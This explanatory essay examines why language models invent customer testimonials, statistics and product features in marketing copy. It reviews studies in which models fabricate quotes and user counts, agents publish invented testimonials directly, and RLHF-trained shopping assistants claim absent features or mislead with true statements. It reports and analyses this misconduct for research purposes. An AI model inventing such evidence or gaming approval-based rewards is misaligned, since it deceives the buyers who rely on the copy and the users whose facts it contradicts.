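Some firms publish material mainly for AI systems to learn from. CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?* describes brands that covertly run "top 10" articles favouring their own products, or post a question on a forum and answer it from another account. Liao Chenxi, a marketing professor at the school, and two colleagues built a game-theory model of this practice. In the model, good products attract genuine praise, while makers of poor products get little and must manufacture it. This is an assumption rather than a measurement, but if it is right, manufactured text will tend to promote the products with the least real evidence behind them.

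Generated copy also reaches the web without any such plan. The Transparency Company had high confidence that AI had partly or entirely written 2.3 million of the 73 million reviews in its dataset, about 3%. Some of these are honest opinions that customers used AI to polish. The search by Brzozowski and Chung described earlier also found names that models favour, such as Sarah Chen, in testimonials on commercial sites. If a later crawl collects such a page, the next model trains on the invented customer's testimonial just as it would on a real customer's.

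Filtering out this text would be difficult. ABC News cites research by Balázs Kovács of Yale, who found that people can't distinguish AI-written reviews from human ones and that some detectors can also misclassify short texts. A filter like DCLM-fasttext could increase the proportion of this text. It favours text that resembles GPT-4's conversations, so the few product pages it keeps might be disproportionately chatbot-written. This is speculation, but researchers could check it by running an AI detector on longer pages before and after filtering.

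The loop can't have started the habit. The Transparency Company first noticed large numbers of AI-written reviews in mid-2023, and models had already learned the form of a sales page from human-written text by then. Generated copy can at most reinforce the habit, and these estimates don't measure by how much.

### Testing whether sales pages are the cause

A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with sales pages and reviews and one without them. Researchers would then give both models the same instruction tuning and the same briefs, and count the unsupported claims in their copy. Without such a result, the claim that sales pages cause the fabrications is an inference.

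Wettig and colleagues did part of this for a different purpose. They looked for the mix of formats that would most improve scores on two question-answering benchmarks. That mix cut product pages from 11.5% to 5.3% of the text, and spam and user reviews to almost nothing. They combined it with a mix of topics chosen in a similar way and trained a model with about 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Its average score across nine benchmarks rose from 51.6% to 54.6%. None of the benchmarks involved writing copy, so the result shows only that a developer can remove much of this text without lowering those scores.

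The outcome of the full experiment is uncertain. A model trained without sales pages might still pick up the form of a testimonial from blogs and marketing tutorials. It might also keep inventing details for reasons unrelated to marketing, such as training that rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. Social proof was also much rarer in the generated shop components discussed earlier than in shops designed by people, so models don't simply reproduce the web's proportions.

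The experiment would be affordable on a small scale. Wettig and colleagues released their labelled corpus and code, and each of their training runs took the equivalent of 183 hours on one high-end graphics processor. A model this small would write poor landing pages, but researchers could give it the first half of a page and measure how much probability it assigns to a customer quote coming next.

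## Why does the model fill the gap instead of leaving it open?

Web text teaches a model what a testimonial looks like, but this doesn't explain why it would write one for Hourfold, which has no customers according to the brief. Training data also includes plenty of bracketed placeholders. The best-developed explanation of why models make things up is that their training and testing reward guessing. This explains fairly well why models tend not to leave blanks, but to explain why they invent a customer, we also need to consider how they learn to follow requests.

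### Facts that appear only once

Researchers call a plausible, confidently stated falsehood a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

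Birthdays are hard because they follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell a new word from patterns in other words, but it can't work out a birthday it has never seen. To estimate how often a model will face such unseen facts, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once indicates how much remains unseen. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, about a fifth of her next sightings will probably be of species new to her.

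Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then about 20% of further statements of this kind would concern a person whose birthday the model has never seen. If it writes a date anyway, it will be right once in 365 times, which gives an error rate of 0.20 × 364/365, or just under 20%. The guaranteed minimum is slightly lower:

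error rate ≥ share seen once − 2 / (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here N is the number of training statements. With 364 wrong dates per person, the minimum is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% minus δ. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the text. It is usually small after pretraining because the −log p penalty pushes the model to match those frequencies.

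The 20 million people serve only to estimate how many others are missing from the training text. The model may have memorised their birthdays, so the errors don't have to be about them. Models rarely get country capitals wrong because every capital appears many times in the training text. The result holds even if that text is free of errors and contains many examples of "I don't know".

The paper's claim that hallucinations are inevitable applies only to models fresh from pretraining, though Santosh Vempala, one of its four authors, makes the broader claim in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*. A system that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Later training could therefore eliminate hallucinations, at least in principle, so their persistence needs a separate explanation.

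### A blank scores zero

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so when a model lacks the information to answer, guessing can only raise its score. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns an average of 0.3 points.

| Scoring | Guess | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty for errors | 0.30 | 0 |
| Errors cost 1 point | −0.40 | 0 |
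| Errors cost 3 points | −1.80 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compared two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini declined many questions and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, so a ranking based on accuracy alone would place it first.

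OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language version of the argument, adds that evaluations contribute to hallucinations indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose between models and training methods. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the point to the scores used in training, arguing that if these favour length and confidence over accuracy, the model shifts towards detailed fabrication.

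The tenth benchmark, WildBench, is the closest to copywriting. It uses tasks from real users, and another language model grades the responses from 1 to 10 against a rubric. An "I don't know" can earn some credit, but Kalai and colleagues note that the rubric may rank it below a "fair" response containing hallucinations. A landing page with a gap might score badly for the same reason, though they didn't test one.

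### A testimonial has no right answer

The theorem about one-off facts assumes that each question has one correct answer and that abstaining is the only other acceptable response. A question about Adam Kalai's birthday, for example, has a correct answer even if the model has never seen it. "What do Hourfold's customers say?" has no correct answer, so more training text couldn't supply one. There are also no facts that appear only once in the training text to count, so the theorem gives no error rate for testimonials.

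The Hourfold brief is an even worse fit, because the model isn't missing any information. "Trusted by 10,000 teams" contradicts the user's own words, which makes it what researchers call an intrinsic hallucination. Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", where DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. They attribute the error to the model being poorly suited to the task, since it processes tokens rather than letters. A model has no such difficulty using the sentence "we don't have any customers yet".

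Most briefs are probably less explicit. The developer of Mayasura, the brand-building tool described earlier, hadn't told the agents that the tool had no users. Kalai and colleagues' definition excludes errors that depend on facts outside the prompt and response, so it doesn't clearly cover the "10,000+ brands" on that page.

The argument about grading also needs adjusting, because a guessed birthday has a small chance of earning a point, while an invented quote has essentially none. If a grader checked the facts, the quote would score no better than a gap. Grading can therefore explain invented quotes only if graders reward complete pages without checking them, or if a habit of guessing learned from exam questions carries over to copywriting. The second explanation is plausible because the same model does both tasks, but it is an assumption.

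When the model fills a gap, it guesses what usually appears at that point in a text. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* gives the example "I went out with my friend Mr. ___". Nobody could know the missing surname, but "Smith" is a sensible guess because it is common. "Maria Jensen" is the same sort of guess, which would help to explain why models return so often to names like Sarah Chen. The incentive to guess leads the model to give an answer, and the answer looks like a testimonial because of the sales pages in the training text.

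Web search can find a real person's birthday, but it can't find a quote from a customer who doesn't exist. Even where sources exist, search leaves many invented details in place. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports results from HalluHard, a test with 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by two more questions. On the research questions, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors from 38.6% to 7%. The rate of claims unsupported by their cited sources fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, so the model still often cited a real source and added details that weren't in it. Models that reasoned for longer also wrote longer answers with more claims, which created more chances for error.

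### Model answers that contain more than the request

Suppose one example in instruction tuning pairs the request "Write a product description for a steel water bottle" with a response that includes "keeps drinks cold for 24 hours". Training raises the probability of every token in that response, including "24". The request contains no number to copy, so the model learns to supply one.

The person who wrote the response may have taken the figure from a real bottle, or may have made it up because the bottle was only an exercise. The training pair looks the same either way. Sales pages also contain details with no visible support, but in a training pair the unsupported detail follows a direct request and is labeled a good answer.

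Researchers have documented this mismatch in data-to-text generation, where a model turns a table or a list of facts into prose. They train the model on source data paired with reference text, the prose it should learn to produce. When the two contain different information, researchers call it source-reference divergence. *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024) describes this divergence as extremely common and gives an example from a set of restaurant descriptions. The reference text describes a restaurant as "reasonably priced", but the source data has nothing about price. Training on this pair teaches the model to add a selling point that isn't in the data.

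In another example, from *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024), the reference text includes "scrolling performer" and "fun game", which are not in the table. The paper gives two main causes for such additions. Dataset builders often take the data and the prose from different places, so the two match only loosely. Source data also tends to be compact and specific, while prose is more general. Both causes seem likely to apply to copywriting examples, since a brief is usually much shorter than the page written from it.

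Such pairs probably teach models to invent. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) names divergence as one of the main reasons for unsupported additions and notes that models usually have no way to allow for it. *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning to Correct Pathological Behaviors in Data-to-Text Generation* (2020) points out that standard automatic measures compare a model's output with the reference text and largely ignore the source. If the reference calls a restaurant reasonably priced, a model that makes the same unsupported claim scores higher than one that leaves it out.

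In *Sticking to the Facts*, Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019) conjectured that a model sometimes writes a content phrase without drawing on the source at all. They built a confidence score to make the model use the source when it needed to, and human judges found the resulting biographies more faithful to the source than those from earlier methods. Similarly, a model writing under a testimonials heading could invent a customer quote if the brief had too little influence on its output.

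These studies concern models trained for a narrow task, so applying them to chatbots is an inference. The restaurant example is the closest they come to marketing. The inference is consistent with work by Gekhman and others, cited by Kalai and colleagues, in which training a model on new information at first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it. One possible reason is that a model trained to state facts it didn't previously have also learns to state facts whether it has them or not.

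The same mechanism would teach the model to leave gaps if enough of the example answers to thin briefs contained placeholders such as "[customer quote here]". Developers rarely publish their full tuning data, so it is hard to tell how often it includes such answers.

### Instructions that rule out a gap

Users and developers often ask for finished work, and a gap makes it look unfinished. For example, *Deception at Scale* asked models for realistic shop components without "general placeholder text", but told them to use a file called "placeholder-image.jpg" for images. The models therefore had an approved way to mark a missing photograph but not a missing fact.

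The researchers had good reason for this instruction, since they wanted realistic components for their annotators to judge and would have learned little from a page of "lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin that designers use. But "placeholder text" can also mean a blank left for a missing fact, and the instruction doesn't distinguish between the two. A request for copy that is "ready to publish" is ambiguous in the same way.

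The instructions still didn't require the models to invent anything. A ratings panel that reads "No reviews yet" looks like part of a real shop and contains no placeholder. A finished Hourfold page could invite visitors to be among the first users. These solutions are harder than filling the usual slot because the model has to write copy that works without the missing evidence. They also conflict with an instruction to maximise sales.

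Every condition in the main experiment banned placeholder text, so the study can't show how much the ban contributed. Repeating the ratings prompts without the ban, and again with an instruction to mark missing facts, would measure its effect directly.

### Can the model tell that the quote is invented?

Asking a model to leave gaps can help only if it can distinguish an invented quote from a supplied one. Models often seem to have some information about their own reliability, but most of the evidence for this comes from factual questions.

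Questioning a model about something it wrote can help show whether the model made it up. If the model cites a journal article, for instance, someone could ask in several separate conversations who wrote it. The model should give the same names each time if the article is real, but may not if it invented the article. Kalai and colleagues cite studies that use such inconsistencies to detect hallucinations, including one by Agrawal and others from 2024 on invented references. They also cite evidence that a model's answers about its own knowledge, and its internal activity, help to predict whether it is right.

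The 2026 paper tested a simple version on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives the shares of correct and wrong answers. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores, since a score that deducts a point per error equals the share correct minus the share wrong.

| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
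| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and about a third for Claude. It also removed some correct answers, which Kalai and colleagues see as an obstacle to adoption when developers compete on accuracy.

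A consistency check might work less well on testimonials, because a model can invent the same detail repeatedly. If a model often used a particular name, such as Elena Vasquez, and gave it to the happy customer both times, the name would pass the check despite being invented.

Interpretability researchers study this question by tracing which internal features become active as a model responds. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) summarises a finding from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In the model Anthropic studied, a circuit that produces "I don't know" was active by default, and a signal for familiar names switched it off. Errors could arise when the name was familiar but the model lacked the requested fact, because the signal still suppressed "I don't know" and the model produced something plausible instead.

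On this account, an unfamiliar name like Hourfold should leave the "I don't know" circuit switched on. But the user asked for a landing page, not for facts about Hourfold, and a circuit that responds to unanswerable questions may have little effect on a writing task. Maria Jensen is a different case because her name comes from the model, not the user. The finding shows that a model can have an internal signal for missing knowledge, but it doesn't show that the signal affects marketing copy.

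The model wouldn't need self-knowledge to check the Hourfold page, because it could compare the draft with the two sentences of the brief. The landing-page system built by Baek and colleagues, discussed earlier, includes a faithfulness check of this kind. An experiment could give a model its own finished page and ask which claims the brief supports. If it correctly identified Maria Jensen as unsupported, then the model had the information it needed but didn't use it while writing.

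Two of ChatGPT's replies in the shoe-shop study, the ones about imaginary loyalty points and actual customer feedback, suggest that this may sometimes be true. In both, the model's wording distinguished the sample from the facts.

### Sample copy or a factual claim?

Those two replies also support a more charitable reading, in which the model is drafting sample copy and isn't claiming that Maria Jensen exists. The copy would then be a performative assertion rather than a sincere one, meaning that speaker and audience both understand that the speaker isn't vouching for its truth. An actor who announces a murder on stage isn't lying, and neither is a student who argues an assigned side in a debate.

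Kalai and colleagues allow for this when they exempt fiction from the falsehoods that training should remove. Much copywriting is similar. A model that writes "You'll love our new sneaker" isn't reporting its own opinion, and the imaginary customers in web designers' sample layouts aren't meant as fact. The shop studies had no real customers to quote. On this reading, the model detects the gap and fills it with an example for the user to replace.

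A performative assertion works only if both sides understand it as one, and the Hourfold user has no sign that the copy is performative. The user supplied facts about a real launch, and the copy mixes them with inventions in the same confident voice, so "syncs with Google Calendar" and "trusted by 10,000 teams" look equally reliable. The "[price]" placeholder also suggests that anything without brackets is ready to use. A human copywriter who wanted to show how a testimonial might read would normally mark it as an example.

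Once the copy is published, any shared understanding behind it is lost, because visitors to the page see neither the brief nor the conversation. As far as they can judge, the seller is sincerely telling them that Maria Jensen used the app and got her Mondays back. An audience understands an actor's announcement as a performance because it can see the stage. The same announcement copied into a newspaper would be a false report, and a landing page likewise gives visitors no sign that the testimonial is invented.

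The Mayasura case had hardly any drafting stage, because the agents wrote the testimonials straight into the landing page. As more work goes through agents that publish or deploy their own output, it becomes harder to argue that the text was only a draft.

If the model is knowingly writing samples, adding "This page goes live tonight and nobody will edit it" to the brief should make it stop or mark them. If it is filling slots out of habit, the sentence should make less difference. Results from factual questions fall somewhere between these predictions. When Kalai and colleagues told four models the penalty for an error, the models abstained more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four still guessed so often that they would have scored higher by never answering.

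<!-- Correction to the first section, with the link removed: It also expects an advertiser who writes "doctors recommend" to have at least the level of support it advertises. -->

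## What does training on approval or sales add?

Preference training rewards responses that raters score highly, and some companies train advertising models on clicks or purchases. Both methods can make a model invent more evidence, because the reward usually comes before anyone has checked the claims. In the clearest experiment, training a shopping assistant to satisfy customers roughly quadrupled how often it claimed a product had a feature when the product data left that feature blank. Training models to persuade simulated buyers had much smaller effects.

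### How much checking makes honesty pay

Imagine a grader scoring landing pages for Hourfold, the scheduling app with no customers. The grader gives 1.0 to a page with a specific customer quote and 0.4 to a page with a placeholder, which looks unfinished. Sometimes the grader also checks whether the customer exists, and deducts 3 points if the quote turns out to be invented. If c is the share of quotes the grader checks, then:

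average score for an invented quote = 1.0 − 3c

This is higher than 0.4 whenever c is below 0.2, so fabrication pays until the grader checks more than 20% of quotes.

The threshold is the placeholder's disadvantage divided by the deduction, or 0.6 / 3 = 20%. If the deduction were 1 point, the grader would have to check more than 60% of quotes. If the deduction stayed at 3 but placeholders scored 0.9, checking 4% would be enough. Factual tests that give no credit for "I don't know" create a similar incentive to guess.

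Small differences in score can change a model's behaviour a lot. During preference training, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the model's output drifts from what it wrote before that training, and a weight, β, sets how strict the penalty is. With the standard penalty, the strategy that scores best after the subtraction multiplies the odds of a quote over a placeholder by e^(d / β), where d is the quote's average score minus the placeholder's, both before the penalty. The table assumes that β is 0.1 and that the model used quotes and placeholders equally often before preference training.

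| Quotes checked | Average score, invented quote | Score, placeholder | Pages with an invented quote after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 95% |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 30% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5% |

Checking one quote in ten barely helps. Real training may not reach the best-scoring strategy, so the last column probably exaggerates the effect. But people who rate marketing drafts have little chance to look up a customer, so the real checking rate may be close to zero.

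### A shopping assistant that learns to please

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF. "Bullshit" here is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true.

In each of their 1,200 scenarios, a customer chooses between three products and can see only the prices, while the assistant can also see a table of each product's features. The customer asks for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. For the cheapest product, the researchers made the table show that it had the feature, show that it didn't, or leave the entry blank. Another language model then classified what the assistant claimed. These are the results for Llama-3-8b.

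| Entry in the table | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after | Left it uncertain, before RLHF | Left it uncertain, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Blank | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

The assistant's claims matched the table 71% of the time before RLHF and 44% afterwards, if the three conditions count equally. Llama-2-7b changed similarly, with claims about a blank feature rising from 22.3% to 79.1%.

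The blank entry is the closest match to a thin brief. When a user asks for a landing page without mentioning customers, the model is missing information, like the assistant with a gap in its table. Either can honestly admit the gap or write around it, or can fill it with whatever the reader hopes to find. The brief for Hourfold states that the app has no customers, so it is more like the third row, where false claims also became far more common.

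The analogy isn't perfect. A television with a blank entry still has some kind of screen, so a claim about it might be right by luck, but a customer quote for Hourfold couldn't be right even by luck. The assistant was also answering a direct question about the feature, while a copywriting model often adds evidence without being asked.

Liang and colleagues also argue that RLHF increases deception more when the truth is unknown. The increase was larger in percentage points (63.6 for a blank entry, 56.1 for a missing feature) and on the odds-based test they used. But claims about missing features grew by a larger multiple, nearly sixfold compared with fourfold, so it seems safest to say that both increases were large.

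### Measuring indifference to truth

The assistant might have made more false claims because RLHF had damaged its grasp of the product table. To test this, Liang and colleagues asked the models multiple-choice questions about the features and recorded the probability they gave to each answer. They treated this probability as the model's belief and compared it with what the model told the customer. Their Bullshit Index is:

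BI = 1 − |r|

r = (average belief when claiming − average belief when denying) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between beliefs and claims, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true. An index near 1 means the claims are almost unrelated to the beliefs, while an index near 0 means they are strongly related, as they would be if the model were honest or if it always claimed the opposite of what it believed.

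Suppose a model claims a feature for half of the products. Its average belief that a product has the feature is 0.8 for those products and 0.2 for the rest, and the spread of its beliefs, σ, is 0.35. Then r is 0.6 / 0.35 × 0.5, or 0.86, and the index is 0.14. After training, the model claims the feature for 90% of products, with average beliefs of 0.52 for those and 0.32 for the rest. The overall average and spread of its beliefs can be the same as before, but r drops to 0.17 and the index rises to 0.83.

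In the experiment, the index rose from 0.379 to 0.665. Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF made the model less likely to report the truth but did little to distort its information about what was true. This suggests that a model can have usable information and still write something else, so a model that invents a quote may still be able to tell it from a supplied one. However, the index tends to rise whenever a model makes nearly the same claim every time, so it can't show why the claims stopped varying.

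### How far the shopping result extends

Liang and colleagues used RLHF to tune models of about seven or eight billion parameters for the customer's immediate satisfaction. Developers of commercial products, by contrast, train on a much wider range of requests and can also reward honesty. The tuned models' unverified claims rose by 55.6% in the shopping scenarios, but only by 9.4% on a broader set covering 100 kinds of assistant and by 4.2% on political questions. The language model that did the labelling agreed with the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but the humans often disagreed with one another.

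The researchers also tested commercial models, but without versions from before preference training, so those results can't show what the training did. In these tests, a prompt that asked the model to serve both the user and an institution with corporate interests raised unverified claims by about 26% in GPT-4o-mini and 27% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A copywriting request creates a similar conflict, because the model writes for the seller while the reader relies on the copy.

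One example from these tests closely resembles a fabricated testimonial. The researchers told OpenAI's o3-mini to act as a health consultant recommending a supplement that used natural ingredients and wasn't fully tested. The model disclosed the lack of testing and the possible side effects, but it also wrote that the supplement had already made a positive difference for "many users", although the prompt had mentioned no users.

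Asking the models to reason before answering increased unverified claims by 16.4% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet but reduced them in Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70b. Newer models may well behave differently.

Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. After RLHF, it did nearly twice as much harm to customers' purchases as before, while the harm from unverified claims stayed about the same. For marketing copy, this suggests that a grader who penalised only invented facts might teach the model to mislead with true ones.

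### Voters reward citations that don't support the claim

Liang and colleagues' models learned from feedback in an artificial shop. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about the preferences of real users. On the study's website, people asked questions, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search, and could vote for the better one. The researchers collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes over seven weeks in 2025.

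To find out what the voters liked, the researchers fitted a model in which each feature of an answer adds to its chance of winning:

odds that A beats B = e^(difference in model strength + β₁ × difference in feature 1 + …)

Answers with more citations tended to win (β = 0.209). For about 800 conversations, the team used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. On the study's standardised scale, one more unit of supporting citations multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.34 (β = 0.29), and one more unit of irrelevant citations multiplied them by about 1.31 (β = 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

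If a developer used such votes as a reward, a citation would earn nearly as much whether or not it supported the claim. Loosely related sources would then have an advantage, since they take less work to find than relevant ones. An invented testimonial has a similar advantage because it looks like evidence and raters rarely have a reason to check it.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that the finding is only a correlation. Voters also preferred longer answers (β = 0.334), which have room for more citations of every kind, so part of the effect could come from length. Citations weren't decisive either, since the three most successful models were all reasoning models, which cited fewer sources than comparable models without reasoning. Applying the result to marketing copy is an inference, because citations in search answers aren't customer quotes.

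### Sales pitches trained on simulated buyers

An advertiser might care more about sales than ratings. El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. The model wrote two pitches for each product, and 20 simulated shoppers chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played the shoppers from short biographies, some of them fictional. The paper's two sample biographies are of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

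The researchers tried two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the pitch that most shoppers preferred, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand, and discards the losing pitch. Text feedback adds to this by also training the model to predict what each shopper thought of the two pitches. The idea is that comments can identify which parts of a pitch worked, whereas training only on shoppers' choices rewards everything in the winning pitch.

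GPT-4o then judged whether pitches for 1,024 new products were likely to count as unfair or deceptive.

| Model and method | Win rate against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
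| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |

El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in their tables the two figures come from different training methods. Llama gained 6.3 points with rejection fine-tuning, while the 14% rise came from text feedback, which gained 5.9 points. The "increase in sales" is measured by win rate in head-to-head choices, so it doesn't mean 6.3% more units sold.

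The 14% rise is small in absolute terms. The rate went from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times, and in two runs the trained and untrained models had the same rate, 2.54%. The entire difference comes from the other run, in which the untrained model scored unusually low.

Other results in the paper are stronger. When El and Zou described the shoppers by age, sex, education, income and location rather than with biographies, text feedback raised Llama's rate from 2.44% to 3.58%, or from about 25 pitches to 37. Every run after training had a higher rate than every run before it. These increases occurred even though the prompt told the model to stay true to the product description.

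In the paper's example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention what the case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch praised "high-quality materials", which is close to puffery. After text feedback, it described soft, flexible silicone, which the product description never mentioned. The model had invented a product feature, though not a customer or a statistic.

The true rates could be considerably higher than the GPT-4o check found. The check covered deceptive conduct in general, so it didn't count every claim that was missing from the description. People agreed with it on 18 of the 20 pitches they reviewed, but that sample is too small to show how many misleading pitches it missed among the roughly 97% that it passed.

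### Did the inventions win the sales?

El and Zou also tested Llama's text-feedback pitches on 38 people, who chose the product description that would make them more likely to buy. Across 49 comparisons, participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). The reported p-value of 0.00016 overstates the certainty because it treats every choice as independent, even though each person made about 24 choices and many people judged the same product. Still, the result closely matches the simulated win rate.

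The trained model probably won mainly by writing more appealing copy, not by fabricating claims. If 2.6% of its pitches were misleading, only one or two of the 49 descriptions would have been, far too few to explain most of the 56.2%. Qwen's results also suggest that misrepresentation contributes little to sales, since Qwen had the largest relative increases in misrepresentation and almost no gain in sales.

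This leaves open why misrepresentation rose at all. One possible explanation is that the shoppers' choice, like a rater's score, rewards the whole pitch, so invented details could become more common without having persuaded anyone. Over many comparisons, though, that should happen only if they tend to appear in winning pitches. Another is that training encourages a more enthusiastic style with more specific detail, some of which the model has to make up. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

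### Advertising models trained on clicks

Meta has trained a model on real advertising results. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, which rewrites an advertiser's text into several variations. Its reward comes from pairs of old Facebook ads that had the same image and audience but different wording. The researchers marked the ad in each pair with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) as the better one, then trained AdLlama on these pairs much as in RLHF, with clicks in place of ratings.

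In a randomized trial from February to April 2024, 34,849 US advertisers got either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate curated ads. AdLlama raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or about two extra clicks per thousand views, a relative gain of 6.7% (p = 0.03). Advertisers also created 18.5% more ad variations with it.

Neither result measures whether the ads were true. Readers click before they can test the product, so an ad that exaggerates can earn as much reward as an honest one, or more. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward leaves out creativity, whether the ad follows the advertiser's instructions, and the variety of ads on the platform, but they don't list truthfulness among these limitations.

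AdLlama's design offers some protection against fabrication. The model starts from an ad a person wrote, so it has fewer gaps to fill than a model given a two-sentence brief. The advertiser also has to select a variation before anyone sees it, and should know whether the business has 10,000 customers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future version could weight clicks by how likely advertisers are to select the text, so that training also reflects their judgement. This would discourage fabrication only if advertisers rejected flattering claims they knew to be false.

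Other researchers are working on similar systems. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) sets the goal of beating the click-through rate of human-written ad text:

goal = average of (click-through rate of the generated text − click-through rate of the human text)

Merchants, who know their own products, often write the human version. Under this formula, an invented claim that attracted more clicks than the merchant's honest one would count as an improvement. *RELATE* (2026) proposes a reward that combines creative quality, diversity and conversion rate, the share of people who do what the advertiser wants, such as buying. Advertisers care more about purchases than clicks, but buyers usually pay before they can find out whether a claim was true. How much such a system discourages fabrication would therefore depend on what its quality score checks.

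### When the same training reduces invention

Training on approval doesn't always increase fabrication. El and Zou also ran versions of their experiment with election speeches and social media posts. For these, they asked GPT-4o whether the text introduced numbers that weren't in the source, which is much closer to this definition of fabrication. The table shows how often it did, for the simulated audience that had biographies.

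| Model and task | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, election speeches | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Llama, election speeches | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media posts | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Invented numbers became more common in three of the four rows but rarer in Llama's posts, even though those posts also won more simulated likes. One possible reason is that Llama started with the highest rate and the audience disliked its extra numbers, but El and Zou don't test this. With the demographic audience, the average change for election speeches was zero. The effect seems to depend on the model, the audience and the kind of text, so training a model on sales may not make it invent more statistics.

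One approach is to change when people give feedback. The project page for *Machine Bullshit* (2025) attributes part of the problem to raters who approve of an answer while guessing how things will turn out. For example, a customer falsely told that a television has an OLED screen is pleased until it arrives. The proposed alternative, hindsight simulation, simulates the outcome before asking for feedback. The page reports that this drastically reduces misalignment, the gap between what the model learns to do and what serves the user.

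This should work best when the outcome exposes the false claim, as it would if a buyer found that an advertised feature was missing. An invented testimonial is harder to catch this way. A company could buy Hourfold because of Maria Jensen's quote, find the app useful and never learn that she doesn't exist. A rater who saw that outcome would still approve of the page.

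## Why do readers find the inventions believable?

Visitors to the Hourfold page have no practical way to check whether Maria Jensen exists or who measured the 37%, so they have to judge both claims by appearance. An invented claim can look just like a real one. The clearest evidence comes from fake product reviews, which people couldn't tell from real ones even when looking for fakes. Evidence is more mixed on whether exact numbers convince people better than round ones.

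### Other customers and experts

According to the heuristic-systematic model, which the psychologist Shelly Chaiken proposed in 1980, people can work through the content of a message, rely on shortcuts, or do both at once. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) gives the apparent authority of the source and the degree of social consensus as examples of these shortcuts. "Recommended by productivity experts" appeals to authority, and "Trusted by 10,000 teams" appeals to consensus.

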